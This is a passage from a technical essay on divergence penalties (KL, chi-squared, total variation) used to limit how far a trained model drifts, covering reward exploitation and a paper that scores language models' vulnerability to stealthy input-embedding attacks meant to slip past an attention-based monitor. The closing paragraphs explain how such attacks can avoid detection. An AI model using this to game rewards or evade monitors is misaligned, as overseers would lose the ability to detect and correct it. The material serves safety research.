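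They do not conclude that another distance would work better. They argue that total variation would fail even if the imitation were perfect. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets an agent take, with probability 0.01, an action that the trusted people would never take, whereas D(agent‖people) would be infinite. They propose a different reference, an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This avoids the problem in theory, but this imitator too is impossible to compute exactly.

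### The case for chi-squared divergence

Two other proposals keep the reference but replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(y) − Q(y))²/Q(y). It depends on the average of the ratio P(y)/Q(y) under P, while KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm, so a very large ratio raises the chi-squared divergence far more.

The difference is easy to see in the best model under each penalty. If a developer replaces β D(π‖π₀) with ½ β χ²(π‖π₀), which is about equally strong for small changes, the same derivation as before gives

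π*(y) / π₀(y) = 1 + ( R(y) − λ ) / β

wherever the right side is positive, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The probability now grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the example with β = 0.1 and a mistaken reward of 2, a KL penalty let the harmful answers rise from one in a million to 0.998. A chi-squared penalty lets them rise to about 0.00002.

A chi-squared limit also caps what a model can gain from errors in the reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most

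√( χ²(π‖π₀) · variance of the error under π₀ )

In the heavy-tailed example, the variance is 0.75, so limiting the chi-squared divergence to 1 keeps the rise below 0.87. The manipulation with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. The cap requires a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed errors lack.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes this case for agents that act over many steps. It applies the divergence to the occupancy measure (the distribution of situations and actions that an agent's behaviour produces) rather than to the agent's choice in each situation. The paper proves that optimising a flawed reward with this penalty can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward. Penalties on the occupancy measure did better than penalties on separate choices in each of several benchmark environments with exploitable rewards. Chi-squared often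 achieved a higher true reward than KL divergence and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength. The experiments approximate the divergence with a neural network, so the theorem doesn't cover them exactly.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting when a language model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons. Their method adds a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of direct preference optimisation, a common training method that needs no separate reward model. The method's guarantee requires the data to cover the answers of one good model, not those of every model that training might produce. This requirement is realistic because nobody can collect comparisons for every strange answer a model could learn to give.

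Chi-squared has drawbacks besides the instability that Yao and colleagues found. It has no simple chain rule. For independent tokens, 1 + χ² multiplies from token to token, so a divergence of 0.05 per token becomes about 17,000 over 200 tokens. The logarithm of 1 + χ², which is the Rényi divergence of order 2, is a more manageable 9.8 nats. Chi-squared is also harder to estimate from samples, because a few answers with huge ratios can dominate the average. A chi-squared penalty also slows the rise in probability of rare correct answers as much as that of rare harmful ones.

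### Measuring the effect of compression and attacks

Developers also use KL divergence to report how much a finished model has changed. Dutta and colleagues, in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), compared compressed language models with the originals. Accuracy often stayed about the same while many individual answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. KL divergence correlated well with the number of changed answers, so it can reveal a change that does not show up in accuracy. This correlation across models does not give a limit for any one question, because whether the top answer changes depends on its lead over the second most likely answer.

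Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, use KL divergence to score a model's vulnerability to an attacker who makes small changes to the vectors that represent the input tokens. The score is the largest KL divergence between the attacked and clean next-token distributions, with the attacked one first, that the attacker can cause without exceeding a limit on the size of the changes or setting off a monitor.

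The monitor comes from rational inattention, an economic theory of how people decide when paying attention is costly. A transformer's attention weights are a softmax of relevance scores for the earlier tokens, and economists derive choice probabilities of the same form. Nguyen and Zhu compute, for each attention head (a unit with its own set of weights),

τ ln Σ_i exp(s_i/τ) − max_i s_i

where the s_i are the scores and τ is a constant. The result is close to zero when a head concentrates on one token and is at most τ times the logarithm of the number of tokens. An attack counts as stealthy if the weighted average over all heads stays below a tolerance.

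For a softmax at temperature 1, the KL divergence is at most a quarter of the squared 2-norm of the change in the logits. If a verifier can show that no attack changes the logits by more than 0.44 in 2-norm, the divergence stays below 0.05 nats. By the chain rule, the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so to guarantee a limit for a 200-token answer, a uniform per-token bound has to be at most 1/200 of that limit.

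In Nguyen and Zhu's experiment, GPT-2 and another small model, GPT-Neo-125M, completed sentences that ended in "because it is" with an adjective from a fixed list. GPT-2 had more high-divergence attacks in or near the stealthy region. The attacks came from a gradient search, which may miss the worst one, so the scores are lower bounds on the measure. Nguyen and Zhu did not try another distance, but their examples show why one might matter, since an attack that changed a gate from "open" to "unlocked" counts in the same way as one that changed a restaurant from "open" to "closed".

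Their advice on undetectable attacks also has a limitation. They suggest checking that the matrices which turn tokens into attention keys don't all map the same direction to zero. Even if the matrices pass this check, an attack can leave the scores in one layer unchanged for a fixed query by being perpendicular to one vector per head. GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer and 768 dimensions, so the attacker has at least 756 dimensions to use in that layer.
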